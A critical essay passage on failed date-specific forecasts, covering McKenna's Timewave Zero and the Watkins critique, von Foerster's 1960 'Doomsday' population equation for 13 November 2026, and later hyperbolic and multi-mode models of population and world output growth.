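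In *The Watkins Objection is Not Fatal*, Meyer offered a different defence, separating the wave as a mathematical object from McKenna's interpretation of it. The steps from hexagrams to numbers and from numbers to wave are all explicit, so the wave is well defined whether or not it has anything to do with history. Watkins had never denied this, and had called the wave a "well-defined (if irrelevant) mathematical function". The dispute was over whether it describes novelty, which Meyer conceded is hard to define in a way that would allow a test.

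Meyer also suggested two ways to deal with the half twist. Someone might find a justification for it, though he thought this unlikely, or one could treat it as a misunderstanding by the programmers and drop it. He called the waves with and without the half twist quite similar and proposed checking whether the one without it matched history at least as well. If it did, he argued, Watkins would have improved the theory.

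The first 32 numbers are the same with or without the twist. With the 2012 zero date, they supply the largest term of the fractal sum from about 1654 to 1979, so the two waves have the same broad outline in that period and differ in detail. The outlines can differ more before 1654, but it is still somewhat surprising that McKenna rejected one wave and kept the other.

These efforts left at least four sets of numbers in circulation, which Meyer, in *The Four Number Sets*, names and traces.

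| Number set | Origin |
|---|---|
| Kelley | The original set, printed in 1975, with the half twist |
| Watkins | The same construction without the half twist, found by Meyer in 1994 and named after Watkins |
| Sheliak | The revision McKenna announced in 1997 |
| Huang Ti | A further set, in use by 1998 and unrelated to the first two |

Meyer's later software let users switch between four waves, each with its own rises and falls. A believer could compare all four with history and keep whichever looked best.

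When Watkins asked McKenna why he had gone back to defending the Timewave, McKenna said that the theory was worth spreading even if it had no basis in truth. He argued that if enough people expected a transformation in 2012, they would act in ways that made one more likely. Watkins at first thought this "incredibly irresponsible", though by 2010 he wondered whether McKenna had a point. The argument fails as a defence of the Timewave, because any widely believed date would have the same effect.

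### Matching the wave to history

McKenna tested the wave by looking for descents near events he considered novel. He chose the events himself, after moving the zero date along the calendar until the result looked right. He also had plenty of descents to choose from. *Fractal Time Software Documentation* explains that magnifying almost any part of the wave reveals further ups and downs, and that no part is ever quite flat.

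The freedom to choose the magnification and the zero date makes chance matches more likely. Suppose a wave has nothing to do with history and is falling half of the time at any given magnification. An event then has an even chance of landing on a descent. If one can look at four magnifications, and the wave's direction at each is independent of the others, the event will land on a descent in at least one of them 15 times out of 16. Moving the zero date gives further chances. Ten events will all land on descents by luck in about one alignment out of 1,024, so someone who tries a thousand sufficiently different alignments can expect to find about one that matches them all. Choosing the ten events afterwards makes a match even easier to find, a problem that also affects curves drawn through lists of historical milestones.

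The bombing of Hiroshima, which had led McKenna to 2012, matches the wave badly. In his 2014 article on the zero date, Meyer points out that the wave shows no great descent 24,576 days before its end, wherever one sets the end. The wave is starting to climb at that point. In the fractal sum, the largest term for this period is 4,096 times a number from the list of 384. Since 24,576 is 6 × 4,096, that number is the one at position 6. The wave climbs because, as the end approaches, the position falls from 7 to 4 and the numbers rise from 2 to 3, 4 and then 7.

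With the 2012 zero date, this climb runs from June 1934 to February 1968, and the wave more than doubles in height. On McKenna's interpretation, the decades that brought the Second World War, the atomic bomb, electronic computers and the discovery of DNA's structure moved, on balance, toward habit. He could reply that the climb contains shorter descents, including the one he had found in 1940 and 1941. But then the same year can count as novel at one magnification and habitual at another, so a historian's opinion of that year could support the wave either way.

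McKenna was open about how little the wave specified. In the 1980s he sold advice based on applying it to individual people's lives, which he called "a one-term kind of astrology". In a talk quoted by Whitesides and Hoopes, he said the wave did not define what would happen and "only defines the level of novelty". Without an independent measure of novelty, almost any outcome could be said to fit the wave.

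McKenna did give dates for his forecast of great novelty, between late February and early June 1996. He had named four possible events, but the communists did not return to power in Russia, China did not invade Taiwan, and nobody produced a cure for AIDS or working cold fusion. McKenna pointed instead to his meeting with Watkins. He said it had happened around the time of the wave's largest surge of novelty to date, and suggested that the Timewave might have predicted its own downfall. But Watkins's original article dates the meeting to January, before the surge was due to begin.

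*The "Battle of Hastings" Timewave Zero Resonance*, an article on Meyer's website, made another forecast. It used a form of resonance in which two stretches of the wave have the same shape, although one is not 64 times as far from the end as the other. The Battle of Hastings in October 1066 resonates in this way with 25 October 2008. The article predicted that the last three weeks of October 2008 would bring an event as novel as the battle and similar in kind, probably a military crisis.

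The article also offered the August war between Russia and Georgia, 79 days before the calculated date, as a substitute in case nothing suitable happened. Resonances of this kind are 12,288 days apart, so one could call that an error of only 0.64 percent, though the article expressed doubt about whether this would be properly scientific. By the same reasoning, any event within 79 days of the calculated date would count, a window of more than five months.

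A later addition proposes the global financial crisis instead. It acknowledges that the crisis began a month before the relevant part of the wave and that a financial crisis is not much like a battle, but compares bankers to an invading army to make the two seem more alike. The original forecast did not predict the crisis. The theory could have been tested against a period and a type of event fixed in advance, but these substitutions removed most of the risk that it would fail.

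McKenna proposed one test that did not depend on anyone's view of history. He hoped the wave might predict new large prime numbers. Watkins examined the idea with the software and found no evidence for it.

Nobody appears to have published a blind or statistical test of the Timewave. A fair test would first fix the zero date and the set of numbers. Historians who had never seen the wave would then rate the novelty of many randomly chosen periods of equal length, and someone else would compare their ratings with the wave at one magnification agreed in advance.

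The comparison would also need control waves, built by the same method from other arrangements of the hexagrams. Meyer's WEN_GRPH program can generate the numbers for many of them. The test would first have to remove the long-run trend, because every wave of this kind falls towards its end and would correlate with any general increase in novelty over the centuries. If McKenna's wave still did better than, say, 990 of 1,000 controls, chance would be a poor explanation. The zero date would need a similar check, with the same wave shifted to end on many other dates.

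### 21 December 2012

By February 2012 publishers had released more than 2,000 books about the year's significance, according to Whitesides and Hoopes, who counted only four full treatments by academic scholars. Believers were moving to Bugarach, a village in France, where the mayor had asked for military support in December. McKenna had helped to create this excitement, though most of it concerned the Maya calendar. According to The World (2016), Andrew Wilson, an academic at the University of Derby, traced the date to McKenna's 1975 book and expected "just another Friday morning".

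Some of McKenna's admirers were already looking past the date. *Erowid's The Terence McKenna Thing (2012)* describes a June workshop called "Terence McKenna: Beyond 2012", run by the podcaster Lorenzo Hagerty and the scientist Bruce Damer at the Esalen Institute in California. Recordings from the workshop drew attention to a surprising claim by McKenna's brother Dennis that Terence had almost entirely stopped taking mushrooms in the late 1980s after a disturbing experience.

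McKenna's zero point, 6 a.m. in La Chorrera, was 11 a.m. in London. The physicist Strassler (2012) noted that day, in *It's (not) The End of the World*, that the solstice came eleven minutes later. History did not stop, and the laws of physics did not change. People held festivities in Mexico, Guatemala and other countries of the former Maya civilisation, according to HandWiki's *2012 Phenomenon* (2022).

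The forecast that everything would become connected to everything else clearly failed. McKenna's milder forecast of 1983, that enough people would have merged through electronic media to make the change irreversible, is harder to judge because he never said how many people were enough or what merging would involve. He also never said how wide the "cloud of probability" around the date was, so a miss of any size could fall within it.

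McKenna had died of a brain tumour in April 2000, so Meyer had to decide what to do next. He had criticised the choice of 21 December as early as 1999, and the mathematics did not require it. In January 2014 he proposed 8 July 2018 instead. He assumed that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were the most novel event in living memory, partly because he believed the false conspiracy theory that American officials had demolished the World Trade Center with atomic bombs. The three deepest descents of the wave's last twenty years begin 1,536, 3,136 and 6,144 days before the end. Counting those intervals forward from the attacks gives end dates in 2005, 2010 and 2018, and Meyer chose 2018 because the other two had already passed.

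Meyer also considered the oil embargo of October 1973, which would have put the end in August 2018 if it marked an earlier descent, and President Nixon's 1971 decision to end the dollar's link with gold, which would have put it in June 2016. The choice of event could move the end by years. Moving it to July 2018 also shifted every supposed match with history by about five and a half years. That shift hardly matters for a match with the pyramids, but it would spoil one with a single year such as 1941. Meyer acknowledged that he still had to show that other descents fitted the new date.

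In *Terence McKenna's Timewave Zero Theory*, Meyer accepts that the July 2018 date was also false and that there is no evidence for any other. He still denies that the failure of 2012 by itself disproved the theory, since the theory implies no particular date. But he grants that without a date it has no "explanatory or predictive usefulness".

### Scholars' and biographers' views

In a 2010 essay that Whitesides and Hoopes discuss, two years before the deadline, the historian of religion Wouter Hanegraaff called Watkins's critique the theory's "intellectual Waterloo". He praised McKenna's integrity in accepting that much of his life's work rested on a mistake. He also found the reasoning circular, because McKenna had assumed his conclusion that the world was near the end of a cycle.

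Whitesides and Hoopes think that Hanegraaff gave McKenna too much credit, because Sheliak's revision restored McKenna's faith in the wave. In 1999, a caller on American public radio asked McKenna whether he still believed in the 2012 date. He said yes, and that it was nice to have it to himself while everyone else worried about Y2K, the computer fault expected at the turn of the millennium. Two months later he told Horgan, in an interview published by Scientific American, that he did not really expect an apocalypse on that date. He also called himself a "visionary fool" who promoted "a trillion to one shot" and then had to live with the comic results. The two answers are hard to reconcile, unless he expected something less than an apocalypse or adapted his answer to the listener.

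Hanegraaff saw the Timewave as the origin of the modern New Age belief in a coming transformation. Whitesides and Hoopes trace the 2012 story further back, to Michael Coe's 1966 remarks about the Maya calendar and to the novelist Frank Waters, who adopted Coe's mistaken date of 2011. They study the belief as a myth and show that its promoters revised its history. When *The Invisible Landscape* was reissued in 1994, the McKennas changed "2012" to "December 22, 2012" and gave the Maya calendar a larger place, which made the original theory seem closer to the calendar than it had been.

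They also separate McKenna from José Argüelles, the other main promoter of the date. Argüelles wanted humanity to abandon its technology and return to nature, whereas McKenna expected technology to set people free. This made McKenna attractive to transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits. In January 2012 *An Insufficiently Advanced Technology For McKenna's Magical 2012*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, compared him with Ray Kurzweil and said both expected exponential progress to lead to a singularity. The comparison fits their hopes for technology better than it fits their curves, because the Timewave has no constant doubling time and reaches its endpoint by construction.

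Graham St John, McKenna's biographer, is less interested in whether the wave was correct. He describes it as a performance, a prophecy and a piece of marketed software as well as a theory, and considers the possibility that it was an elaborate joke whose author died before delivering the punchline. He connects the early Timewave with the death of McKenna's mother and draws a parallel with Kurzweil, whose hopes for technology some writers connect with a wish to bring back his dead father.

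Treating the Timewave as art or myth explains its appeal better than the mathematics does, but it can also be a way to avoid criticism. Akers describes this in *Concerning Terence McKenna's Stoned Apes*, which discusses McKenna's theory that psychedelic mushrooms drove human evolution. Some fans insist the theory is a serious hypothesis that scientists have neglected, while others answer any scientific objection by saying it was only a story. McKenna sold software for the Timewave and made dated forecasts, so it is reasonable to judge it by whether those forecasts came true.

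McKenna knew the date hurt his theory's credibility. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin had also expected evolution to culminate in a final union, the Omega Point, but placed it in the remote future. McKenna described Teilhard as "me without drugs or immediacy", and thought people would probably take his theory more seriously if its endpoint were equally far away.

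## The 1960 population equation that pointed to 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster's date also fell within the lifetime of many of his readers, but it came from figures that other people could check. In *Doomsday*, published in Science on 4 November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to estimates of world population. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. The article's full title is "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", and a line beneath it says that population will approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

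### A population that grows faster as it gets larger

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and their numbers roughly follow a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues accepted this for creatures that cannot communicate well, but they suggested that people can form coalitions until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. More people would strengthen the coalition and improve living conditions, so the population's percentage growth rate would rise with its size.

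They called this rate, births minus deaths per person, the "productivity" of the population, which has nothing to do with output per worker. They assumed that it is proportional to N¹ᐟᵏ, where N is the number of people and k is a constant to be found from the data. The population then obeys

dN/dt = a₀N × N¹ᐟᵏ,

and the solution is

N = K/(t* − t)ᵏ,

where a₀ and K are also constants. With k = 1, this is the ordinary hyperbola.

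The three researchers searched the literature for estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and kept 24 after removing any that seemed to copy one another. They found the constants by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors.

| Quantity | Fitted value | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Blow-up date t* | 2026.87 | ± 5.50 years |
| Exponent k | 0.990 | ± 0.009 |
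| Constant K | 1.79 × 10¹¹ | ± 0.14 × 10¹¹ |

The estimates typically differed from the fitted curve by about 7 percent. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, with each doubling taking about half of the time left. The 1960 article prints this fraction as 0.445, but its formula gives 0.50. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. For the curve to hold, the doubling time would have to shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025.

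The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but the stated error runs from May 2021 to May 2032, and any of those roughly 4,000 days would have fit the data almost as well. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen on why the chosen day, a Friday, was picked. Cohen says it was von Foerster's birthday and "it was a joke".

The three were more serious about the year. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960, they wrote, one had to extend the curve only 4 percent beyond the last observation. The 4 percent is measured in calendar years since the time of Christ, but in doublings of the population the extension was infinitely long.

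They also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives a population of about 200,000 a million years ago, and puts a hypothetical Adam, the first person, 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They noted that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

The article addressed the debate over population control, in which pessimists expected famine and optimists trusted technology to prevent it. Population had kept close to one curve through two thousand years of technological upheaval, so von Foerster and his colleagues sided with the optimists about food. They wrote that people's descendants would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve. To avoid this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would hold population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a room's temperature. This would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to an average family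 of just over two children. Methods already under discussion included heavy taxes on larger families and emigration into space, though von Foerster's group regretted that emigrants could not be allowed to return.

Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and was using the prediction to draw attention to the trouble ahead.

### Population against the equation

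Later writers often simplify the formula to N = 215,000/(2027 − t), with N in millions. For 1827, 200 years before the blow-up date, it gives 215,000/200 = 1,075 million people. The number doubles each time the remaining time halves, reaching 2,150 million in 1927, 4,300 million in 1977 and 8,600 million in 2002. The table compares these results with the original formula and with rounded estimates of the actual population.

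| Year | Simplified equation (millions) | Original formula (millions) | Actual population (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1827 | 1,075 | 944 | about 1,100 |
| 1927 | 2,150 | 1,877 | about 2,000 |
| 1977 | 4,300 | 3,732 | about 4,200 |
| 2002 | 8,600 | 7,433 | about 6,300 |

The simplified equation stays within 8 percent of the actual population for 150 years, but 25 years later it is more than a third too high. For 2022, when the population passed 8 billion, it gives 43 billion.

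The original formula's population estimates were too low for decades. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the exchanges between its critics and defenders in Science. The journal printed two batches of readers' letters in 1961, and von Foerster and his colleagues replied in April 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". For demographers, a projection is what follows if certain assumptions hold, and a forecast is what somebody expects to happen. The 1960 equation was a projection because the text beneath the paper's title stated its condition with an "if".

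In July 1975 James Serrin asked in the same journal, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and found that population was keeping up with the equation. Umpleby, a cyberneticist at George Washington University, repeated the check in 1987 under the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The original equation gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4.1 billion, and 4.7 billion for 1987, when there were 5 billion.

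By then, however, growth had stopped following the rule. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.5 percent in 1960, 1.9 percent in 1974 and 2.5 percent in 1987. Actual population went from 3 billion in 1960 to 4 billion in 1974, or about 2 percent a year, faster than the formula required. It then took until 1987 to reach 5 billion, at only 1.7 percent a year. The growth rate therefore fell behind in about the mid-1970s, but the population was by then far enough above the curve that it did not drop below it until the mid-1990s, nearly twenty years later. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993.

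### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster and his colleagues did not explain in detail how a larger coalition speeds up growth. The economist Michael Kremer offered a mechanism in 1993. A thousand villages can use an idea such as crop rotation as easily as one can. If each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and everyone can benefit from them. Kremer also assumed, following the economist Thomas Malthus, that for most of history people turned better technology into more children rather than higher incomes. A larger population therefore had more ideas, and those ideas fed a still larger population.

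These assumptions lead to a hyperbola. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that N people working a fixed area of land produce ANᵇ. The exponent b lies between 0 and 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is A/N¹⁻ᵇ. If population always grows until output per person is back at subsistence, N¹⁻ᵇ has to rise in step with A, so the growth rate of N is the growth rate of A divided by 1 − b. Now let technology grow at a rate gN, in proportion to the number of people having ideas. Then

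dN/dt = gN²/(1 − b),

which is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with C = (1 − b)/g.

Kremer looked for evidence in regions that lost contact with one another when the sea rose at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region, made up of Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania had simpler tools still, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This ranking fits the theory, but it covers only five regions, and differences in climate, crops and animals may explain much of it.

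Victor Yakovenko derives a similar equation without assuming that incomes stay at subsistence. He combines knowledge, technology, infrastructure and living standards into one quantity, "fitness". In his model, the growth rate of population is proportional to fitness, and the growth rate of fitness is proportional to population, so population's growth rate equals a constant plus a multiple of population. The constant dominates while the population is small, which makes growth nearly exponential, but growth becomes hyperbolic once the population is large.

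### How falling birth rates broke the link

Both models assume that new ideas keep leading to more people, which stopped being true in the twentieth century. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Better food, sanitation and medicine first lower death rates, especially among children, while birth rates stay high, so population grows quickly. Birth rates then fall too. Parents no longer need many births for a few children to survive, schooling makes each child more expensive, women have more opportunities outside the home, and contraception makes it easier to limit births. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which rising incomes speed up population growth at first and slow it later.

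World population growth peaked in the 1960s, just after the doomsday article came out, and Shendruk reports that the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. James (2026), in *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*, puts the present average at about 2.2 children per woman. This is close to what von Foerster and his colleagues said their peoplo-stat would have to achieve. Some governments used compulsion, above all China with its one-child policy, but fertility also fell steeply in countries that never had such a policy, including Brazil.

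Sources disagree on whether global fertility has already fallen below replacement, the level at which each generation merely replaces itself. James cites a United Nations projection that this will happen around 2050. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports a newer analysis that it probably already has. Even if that is right, population can keep growing for decades, because the large generations born earlier are still having children and have not yet reached old age.

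### Yakovenko's re-analysis

In 2025 Yakovenko fitted population again, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, and found four periods instead of the one von Foerster and his colleagues had seen.

| Period | Growth | Endpoint of the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BCE | Exponential, with population multiplying by 2.7 in about 2,800 years | None |
| 3000 BCE–1700 CE | Somewhat faster than exponential | Infinite in 3130 |
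| 1700–2000 | Close to hyperbolic | Infinite in 2030 |
| Since 2000 | Slowing | A peak in 2030 |

The fitted date of 2030 is well within the error stated in 1960, so the hyperbola fits the three centuries after 1700. It fits much worse before then. The 1960 formula and Yakovenko's curve both give around 580 million people in 1700, but for the time of Christ the formula gives about 95 million and the curve about 190 million. Because of the population estimates available in 1960, a recent pattern appeared to go back two thousand years.

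The change around 1700 is also a problem for a theory in which only people and ideas matter, because the constant C should then stay the same. In Yakovenko's fits it drops by a factor of four, so a population of a given size suddenly grows four times as fast. He attributes this to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. Fossil fuels may well have driven the acceleration, but almost anything that came with industry would have risen alongside population in those centuries.

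For the years after 2000, Yakovenko replaces the time remaining, t* − t, with

√((t* − t)² + τ²), where τ is 32 years.

The added term has little effect except near 2030, where it keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion and then declines instead of rising to infinity. His explanation is that hyperbolic growth keeps shortening the time population needs to multiply by 2.7, and that this time cannot become much shorter than a human life. On his curve, it never falls below 64 years.

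The growth of the 1960s does not fit that explanation. At 2 percent a year, population multiplies by 2.7 in about 50 years, which is less than the supposed minimum. The peak also looks doubtful, because world population is already about 8.3 billion on the UN's figures. The World Bank series that Yakovenko used is slightly lower, at 8.06 billion in 2023, but growth of about 70 million a year takes it past 8.23 billion in 2026 as well.

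After the peak, the curve falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062, when population would be shrinking by 1.6 percent a year. This decline follows from the formula's symmetry, not from data on births and deaths. The UN's main projection has population peaking in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko thinks that date will keep moving earlier, as it has in recent revisions, and says that a delay of a decade or two would not affect his main findings. A delay of that length would be a large error for a forecast made five years before the event, though it is short compared with 12,000 years of history.

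### November 2026

The equation returned to the news as the date approached. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, called the estimate "dead wrong" and noted that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births. The day before the date, the BBC asked the mathematician Sarah Hart for her view. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explained that the model differs from the Malthusian picture of bacteria in a dish because people can think. Shendruk collected about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world and concluded that we learn more from such dates about the fears of their own time than about the future. Fear of overpopulation was strong in the 1960s, and Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* became a bestseller in 1968.

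Science published a retrospective by Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says that Birchenall credited von Foerster's article for its modelling and early successes and described its final failure, but thinks he missed the irony. In Rocha's view, von Foerster never expected doomsday and wanted to show that complex systems cannot be predicted from their past, because they adapt and regulate themselves. On this reading, von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to produce something like a peoplo-stat.

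Rocha discussed the article with von Foerster, who supported his early career, so he is a well-informed but friendly witness. The 1960 text supports the claim of irony but expresses less confidence about the limit. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that a peoplo-stat would be "extraordinarily difficult" to establish, and that waiting would make it harder because the gap between birth and death rates was "widening every minute". They were urging people to impose a limit rather than expecting one to appear. Within about a decade the gap was narrowing, mostly because of individual families' decisions. In Gibbs, Cohen fairly criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children, though von Foerster had at least identified fertility as what would have to change.

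As a forecast of population, then, the equation failed by an enormous margin. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) gives a more generous reading, that doubling times were shrinking towards zero, so some fundamental change had to be coming. But that conclusion alone doesn't require this equation, because no population can grow forever on a finite planet, and an ordinary exponential curve would have been enough to make the point.

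The hyperbola does set a deadline, well before 2026, for population to leave the curve, because women can have only so many children. The Hutterites, a North American religious community famous for large families, grew at about 4 percent a year for decades, which is near the limit for a healthy population without immigration. The 1960 formula requires 4 percent for the whole world by 2002. A reader in 1960 could therefore have concluded that population would leave the curve by about the end of the century, but not whether the cause would be famine, war or smaller families. Population did leave the curve by then. The article had put its doomsday a quarter of a century later and described a crush that did not happen.

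### Machines in place of people

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander used this history to ask whether the old acceleration could return. World output had also seemed to be heading for infinity in the twenty-first century until its growth stopped accelerating around 1960. Alexander argued that the two changes had the same cause. For thousands of years, more wealth had meant more food, more people and more inventors. Once families began to have fewer children than they could afford to feed, wealth no longer produced inventors at the old rate, and the machines that replaced some of the missing labour could not invent.

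If AI systems could do research, a society could spend its wealth on building more of them without waiting for children to grow up. Their discoveries would make the society wealthier, and it could build still more. Alexander thought that hyperbolic growth might resume even if each system were no smarter than a person, as long as the society could keep buying more research. He expected some other bottleneck to stop it eventually. He called the argument very speculative and credited most of the good ideas in it to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

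Alexander is right about which link in Kremer's loop would change, since the number of researchers would no longer depend on the birth rate. But his argument still depends on Kremer's other assumption, that twice as many researchers make technology advance twice as fast. If discoveries become harder to find, or if research has to wait for experiments and factories, the feedback will be weaker. In the example at the start, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.1 moved the blow-up from 20 years away to 200. The exponent for AI research cannot be estimated from the population record, so the old equation cannot give a new date even if Alexander's argument is correct.

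## Forecasts from the growth of world economic output

Population became a poor measure of what humanity could do once richer families began to have fewer children. Some authors who still saw a long acceleration in history used gross world product instead, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Hanson (1998) argued that population had reflected new abilities well while most people lived near subsistence, but that wealth had since grown faster than population. David Roodman, describing his research for the foundation Open Philanthropy, adds that output is a better guide than population to a society's capacity to innovate.

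### Estimating output before 1800

Most of history has no records of output, so researchers estimate it by multiplying estimates of population and income per person. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence, and it gives a world output of $1.6 billion. By 2019 output had reached $73.6 trillion.

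Maddison estimated average income for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and at shorter intervals after that. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. This assumption is probably wrong for the Black Death, after which the surviving Europeans seem to have become richer. In Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

The economist Brad De Long used a different method for the series Hanson relied on. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when income was higher, and De Long used this relation to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. Maddison estimates that income fell from $467 to $453 between the years 1 and 1000, while De Long estimates that it rose from $404 to $494. De Long also added an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow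 for new and better goods that ordinary statistics miss. Roodman left out this adjustment because goods had also improved before 1800, by an amount nobody can measure.

The population figures are uncertain too. Many come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but researchers have copied and adjusted one another's figures, so the agreement between estimates is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. One widely used database gives uncertainty margins of 1 percent for the year 2000, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE.

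Errors can be even larger for earlier dates. Hanson used an estimate that about half a million people were alive 750,000 years ago. Roodman recalculated it from its original inputs, an inhabited area and a population density, and got 9.65 million.

Estimated income per person hardly changes before 1500, so the early output figures mostly reflect population and are not independent evidence that growth was hyperbolic.

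### A shared blow-up date around 2050

The physicists Johansen and Sornette looked for a finite-time singularity in world population, De Long's output series and six stock market indices. The longest index, the Dow Jones, went back to 1790 with the help of reconstructed prices. Their basic curve was

p(t) = A + B(t* − t)ᶻ,

where A and B are constants and a negative z makes p infinite at t*. With A = 0 and z = −1, it is the ordinary hyperbola. Population gave a blow-up date of 2078, the Dow 2068 and the S&P, another American index, 2067.

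The data swung above and below these curves in a way that Johansen and Sornette thought was more than noise. They therefore added a wave:

p(t) = A + (t* − t)ᶻ × [B + C cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)].

Because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, each swing is shorter than the one before by a constant factor, about 2.8 for population. The Timewave's cycles shrink in the same way, by a factor of 64. Adding the cosine cut the typical error for population to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the predicted date to 2056. But the formula has seven adjustable constants and the population series had fewer than twenty points, so a much better fit is unsurprising.

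To test the date, they repeated the fit with some points added or removed. Leaving out the earliest points gave dates from 2053 to 2059. Ending the series in 1990 or 1980 gave 2043, and ending it in 1970 gave 2034. They set aside the 2034 result as inconsistent with the others, which ran from 2043 to 2062, and summarized the remaining dates as 2052 ± 10. The margin therefore describes how far seven fits to nearly the same data differed, and is not a probability range. The date also tended to move later as the series grew longer.

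World output contributed less to this date than the paper's summary suggests. Johansen and Sornette fixed t* at 2040, 2050 and 2060 rather than estimating it from the output data, and found that the curve described output satisfactorily each time. Their economic evidence for a date near 2052 came mainly from the Dow, to which they fitted an even more complex formula. They discarded most of the solutions because the constants looked implausible and kept five, with dates of 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. The errors of the first two differed by less than a hundredth of a percent.

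The preferred solution put the Dow, then around 11,000, at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. Johansen and Sornette advised taking their extrapolation with a "hand-full of salt". The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, so the first forecast was a few years early. A forecast of steady 6 percent annual growth would have been as accurate, reaching 36,000 in 2020. To reach 100,000 in 2026, the Dow would have had to grow to two and a half times its May 2024 level in less than three years.

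They thought the singularity marked the end of an era that more inventions of the familiar kind could not prolong, because such inventions drove the acceleration. Afterwards there might be a severe recession on a damaged planet, a society that valued knowledge above material wealth, or a new period of growth in space. They knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970, but compared this to a coin spinning on a table, which turns ever faster until friction stops it shortly before the mathematical singularity. They also noted that eighty years is only 4 percent of two thousand. The coin comparison shows that a slowdown is compatible with their theory, but it also makes the theory hard to test, because both faster and slower growth can count as signs that the end is near.

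### Growth in separate modes

Hanson thought history looked less like one accelerating curve than like a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. He used 54 estimates of world output reaching back two million years. In his simplest model, output is the sum of several exponential curves. The slow ones dominate at first, and the fast ones overtake them later. He preferred a version that combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

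(xᵃ + yᵃ)¹ᐟᵃ,

where a determines how abruptly one replaces the other. With a = 1, this is the ordinary sum. With a very large a, the economy switches at once to the faster mode, and with a close to zero the two blend over a long time.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
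| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Hanson's formula had an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison was uneven because Hanson's formula has eight constants and a hyperbola has only two or three. Still, it showed that a curve does not have to reach infinity at a finite date to fit the long record.

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would resemble earlier ones. Each had doubled output more than a hundred times as fast as its predecessor, so the next would have a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The start date depended on which earlier pattern he assumed would repeat. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the new mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Treating the growth of animal brains as an even earlier mode gave 2072. Counting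 doublings of each mode's own contribution, instead of total output, gave 2067, 2075 or 2120.

Hanson tested the method by using only data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would multiply by 35 over the twentieth century, and it multiplied by 37. His preferred model predicted a factor of only 22 and put the start of industry's dominance in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method was better at estimating growth rates than dates. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

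In Hanson's formula, the growth rate when industry overtakes farming is the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5 percent a year. The world economy grew at about 3 percent a year around 2020, excluding the pandemic and the rebound from it. The estimated growth rate of the industrial mode therefore looks too high, and the forecast for the next mode was a multiple of that estimate.

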